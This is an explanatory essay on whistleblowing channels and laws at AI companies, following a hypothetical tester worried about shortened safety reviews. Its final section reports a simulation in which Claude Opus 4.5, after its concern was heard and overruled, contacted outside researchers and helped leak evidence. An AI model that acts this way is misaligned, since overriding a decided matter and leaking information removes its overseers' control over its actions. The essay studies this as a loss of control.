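A tester may notice a problem that doesn't qualify for a reporting channel or legal protection. Suppose her company announces a "faster review process", and she worries about it but knows of no broken rule. Whether she can use a particular channel or law depends on what it requires her to believe.

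### OpenAI's two kinds of report

OpenAI published its internal reporting rules, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, in October 2024. The list of reportable concerns in that version ended with "Other violations of law, regulation, or OpenAI policies". A worried tester who could not point to a violation might have concluded that the policy did not apply to her.

The version OpenAI (2026) released in January added a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns", which includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". The examples include gaps in "launch processes" and in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). The tester could therefore report the faster review without claiming anyone had broken a rule. But OpenAI handles such a concern differently from a report of misconduct.

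| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tries to find out | Whether someone violated a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| How | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | The compliance team consults experts, without a formal investigation |
| Deadlines in the policy | Acknowledgment within 2 business days, and normally an update within 30 days | None stated |

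The compliance team can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It can also conclude that the concern raises "a business or policy decision" that managers are making with "appropriate stakeholder involvement". That conclusion could restore the efficiency frame even after the tester has recognized it as misleading. The manager who wrote the turnaround memo asked the testers which tests to drop, so a reviewer could truthfully record that they were involved, even though nobody had asked whether one week was enough.

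The requirement of sufficient information gives the tester a better argument. If she can show that the manager does not know which tests have no substitute, the compliance team has a reason to act without having to decide how long testing should last.

In its policy, OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable, since a company cannot reconsider every decision that someone disputes. But the turnaround memo is well-meant and gives reasons, so a hesitant tester might decide that her worry is only a disagreement.

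The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the revised policy at least partly addresses eight of them, and calls it the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. The policy still offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

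### Channels for broken rules

The reporting policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the company handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. If the scaling policy does not say how long a test must take, shortening a test from four weeks to one may comply with it, leaving the tester no breach to report. Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach by revising the scaling policy, as it did when it removed its pledge to halt development.

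Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Under the company's October 2024 rules, the same officer helped decide whether to release a model. An employee who thinks a release decision was wrong might therefore have to report it to one of the people who made it, or accuse that person of misconduct to reach someone else.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on whether their published safety frameworks commit them to a culture of speaking up, with credit for measures such as anonymous channels and protection from retaliation. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent, OpenAI scored 25 percent, and the other seven scored 10 percent or less. The scores are based on written promises, which may differ from what the companies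 do.

The scores are a poor guide to which company's channel the worried tester could use. In its framework, Anthropic promises a way to report "noncompliance with this policy", and G42's framework covers security incidents and compliance issues. xAI's protects reports of noncompliance, including reports to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A faster review might not fall under any of these. OpenAI scored low because it did not promise protection from retaliation in its framework, but it does in its separate Raising Concerns Policy. That policy's definition also fits her worry best.

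Companies can define reportable concerns more broadly without inviting complaints about everything. A survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, included a separate category for "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". A company that adopted this wording would still require concerns to be credible and about safety.

Employees also need access to the policy before they have a concern to report. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. In another survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI explained that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". Most workplace rules apply only to employees, but without a published policy, job applicants and outside experts cannot judge whether the protection is adequate.

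### Agreements never to criticize OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred signers from mentioning them, so few outsiders knew they existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. On May 17, Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and the next day Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested equity. The company then promised to drop the clauses and release most former employees from them. Altman said he had not known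 about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

Kokotajlo helped organize the 2024 letter on confidentiality agreements mentioned earlier, known as "Right to Warn". Its 13 signers asked companies to make four commitments:

- to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of the company over risks;
- to create an anonymous process for reporting concerns;
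- to support a culture of open criticism;
- to refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

The first of these would help our tester most directly. An agreement never to criticize a company covers all criticism, even a mild remark that reviews have become too short. Once the agreement is gone, former employees can make that remark without proving a danger or a violation. They can also describe a decision as a safety question to colleagues who have only seen it described as an efficiency measure.

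Former employees may still be unable to give details. Kokotajlo pointed out that he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced its revised policy that staff may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. A former tester could probably write that OpenAI tests too quickly, but perhaps not name a test it dropped.

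In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The SEC has not publicly said whether it acted on the complaint. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements, also dropped them and said it would not enforce them in existing agreements.

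### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. It protects employees who report a reasonable belief that their company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

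The threshold is based on the size of the disaster, so 40 injuries fall below it even if a tester is almost certain that skipping a test will lead to them. A small chance of thousands of deaths is above the threshold, but without the test's results, the tester may struggle to show that the danger is specific.

A safety employee may do better to report a violation than a danger. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises four weeks of testing and the company cuts it to one, the employee can report the cut even if she cannot say whom it would hurt. However, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the company could rewrite the framework before cutting the testing.

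California's AI law protects only "covered employees", meaning people responsible for addressing critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law would cover a biologist on the safety team but perhaps not the engineer who runs the testing software, even though the engineer may be the one who knows that a supposedly duplicate test has no substitute. Framing a change as an efficiency measure could make this worse. If a company moves a review from the safety team to the product team, it is unclear whether the new reviewers are responsible for safety risks in the law's sense.

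SB 53 also regulates companies' internal reporting channels. According to AIWI, large developers must let employees report anonymously, update them monthly on their reports, inform officers and directors of the reports quarterly, and remind employees of their rights yearly. The quarterly updates may matter most, because they could tell directors about a concern that a manager has dismissed. The yearly reminders may do little by themselves, since the training described earlier did not predict whether US federal employees reported.

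An employee who loses her job after reporting still has to show that the two events are connected. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier for employees by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer.

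AI companies have been divided about such laws, sometimes internally. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

### Europe and the proposed federal law

The European Union's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Starting in August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. The directive covers many more people than SB 53. OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers among those it protects, so an outside evaluator who helped run the tests could qualify.

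Protection still covers only reports about breaches of law. OpenAI's policy says that in the EU it protects good-faith reports of "potential breaches", even when how the law applies is uncertain. This would help a tester who suspects that one week of testing falls short of the company's legal duties, but not one who thinks it is legal but unwise.

Going to the press is riskier. EU law protects employees who do so only in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time, or when the employee reasonably believes there is "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". Any harm from a shorter test may appear only months later, so the danger would seldom look imminent.

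For Ireland, OpenAI's policy also lists "actions endangering health, safety, or the environment" among the wrongdoings that people can report. A tester in Dublin might therefore be able to report the faster review as a danger, while a colleague elsewhere would first have to identify a breach.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Many existing laws protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and the Supreme Court has ruled that one of the main financial laws, Dodd-Frank, does not protect people who report only within their company. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 and sent it to committee. In June 2026, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. As of August 20, neither version had become law. The *Great American Artificial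 Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader House discussion draft, also has a section on whistleblowers.

The Grassley bill would protect AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. They would not need to identify a violation, and the danger would not have to reach the threshold in California's SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this matters because many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal. They add that federal employees have had the same standard for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. They are advocates for AI whistleblowers (Koch leads AIWI), but the comparison with SB 53 does not depend on their opinion of the bill.

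Our tester would probably find the "specific" requirement harder to meet. "Reviews are getting faster" describes no particular danger, while "We are dropping the only test that finds dangerous biological advice in long conversations" comes much closer. She can write the second sentence only if she knows which tests the company is dropping, and the turnaround memo does not list them. A rule requiring managers to list the safety checks they remove would therefore also make the law easier to use.

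Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could also leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The defense amendment would cover contractors.

### Whether the channels work

AI companies publish few figures on how many reports they receive or what becomes of them, so there is little direct evidence about their reporting channels. Even if a company published a low number, it could mean that the company has few problems, that employees distrust the hotline, or that managers describe problems in ways that keep people from noticing them.

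AIWI cites evidence from other industries that well-designed reporting systems reduce misconduct. But companies that take problems seriously may have both better reporting systems and less misconduct, so careful comparisons are needed to show that the systems themselves cause the reduction.

Internal reporting can also expose people to retaliation. AIWI reports that the whistleblower had first reported within the company in 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021, and in 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. These figures describe different groups, so the relative risk depends on what share of all whistleblowers report internally first. If the share is 75 percent, those who do are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who don't. At 90 percent they are about twice as likely, and at 95 percent there is no difference. A company can't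 easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so going straight to a regulator may be safer even if managers are no more hostile to internal reports than to external ones.

AIWI's *Case Studies* collects 22 cases from AI and technology companies, 6 of which name the whistleblower. In most of the named cases, the whistleblower first raised the concern internally and went to regulators or the public when that failed. For example, Shane Jones reported, first within Microsoft and then outside it, that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and he still works there.

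The collection cannot show how often internal channels fail. AIWI found more than 70 cases and published 22. It relied on public information, so it would miss a tester who persuades her manager to restore a test, or one who gives up after her first email. AIWI says that all the named cases affected the company, but it counts increased public scrutiny as an effect, which almost any case that reaches the press produces. AIWI asked the whistleblowers for comments on the case studies but did not contact the companies.

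One of the anonymous cases closely resembles the turnaround memo. AIWI reports that the time for safety evaluations of flagship models fell "from months to days". At least one person evidently saw this as a safety problem and told outsiders, but the public record cannot show how many colleagues saw it only as a faster process.

To test whether its reporting channel can also help people recognize dangers, a company could add a short notice to a random half of its efficiency proposals. The notice would say that gaps in testing count as a safety concern and link to the hotline. If the proposals with the notice drew more well-founded reports than the others, the notice would be prompting reports that a policy on the company website does not. The company would also have to count concerns sent to managers, because the notice might lead people to object without using the hotline.

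### An AI model that kept objecting

Safety objections may also come from AI systems. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 play an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team, with instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The model found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of an upcoming model and emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had seen the evidence and would proceed. Claude wrote that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers and helped a fictional junior employee leak the evidence. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, saw this as a loss of control even if the motives were ethical, because nobody had told the model to leak anything and a future model might override people for worse reasons.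 He also asked who would be accountable for the leak. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. The simulation led the model to explicit evidence of a safety problem, so it does not show whether Claude would have noticed one in a memo about turnaround.
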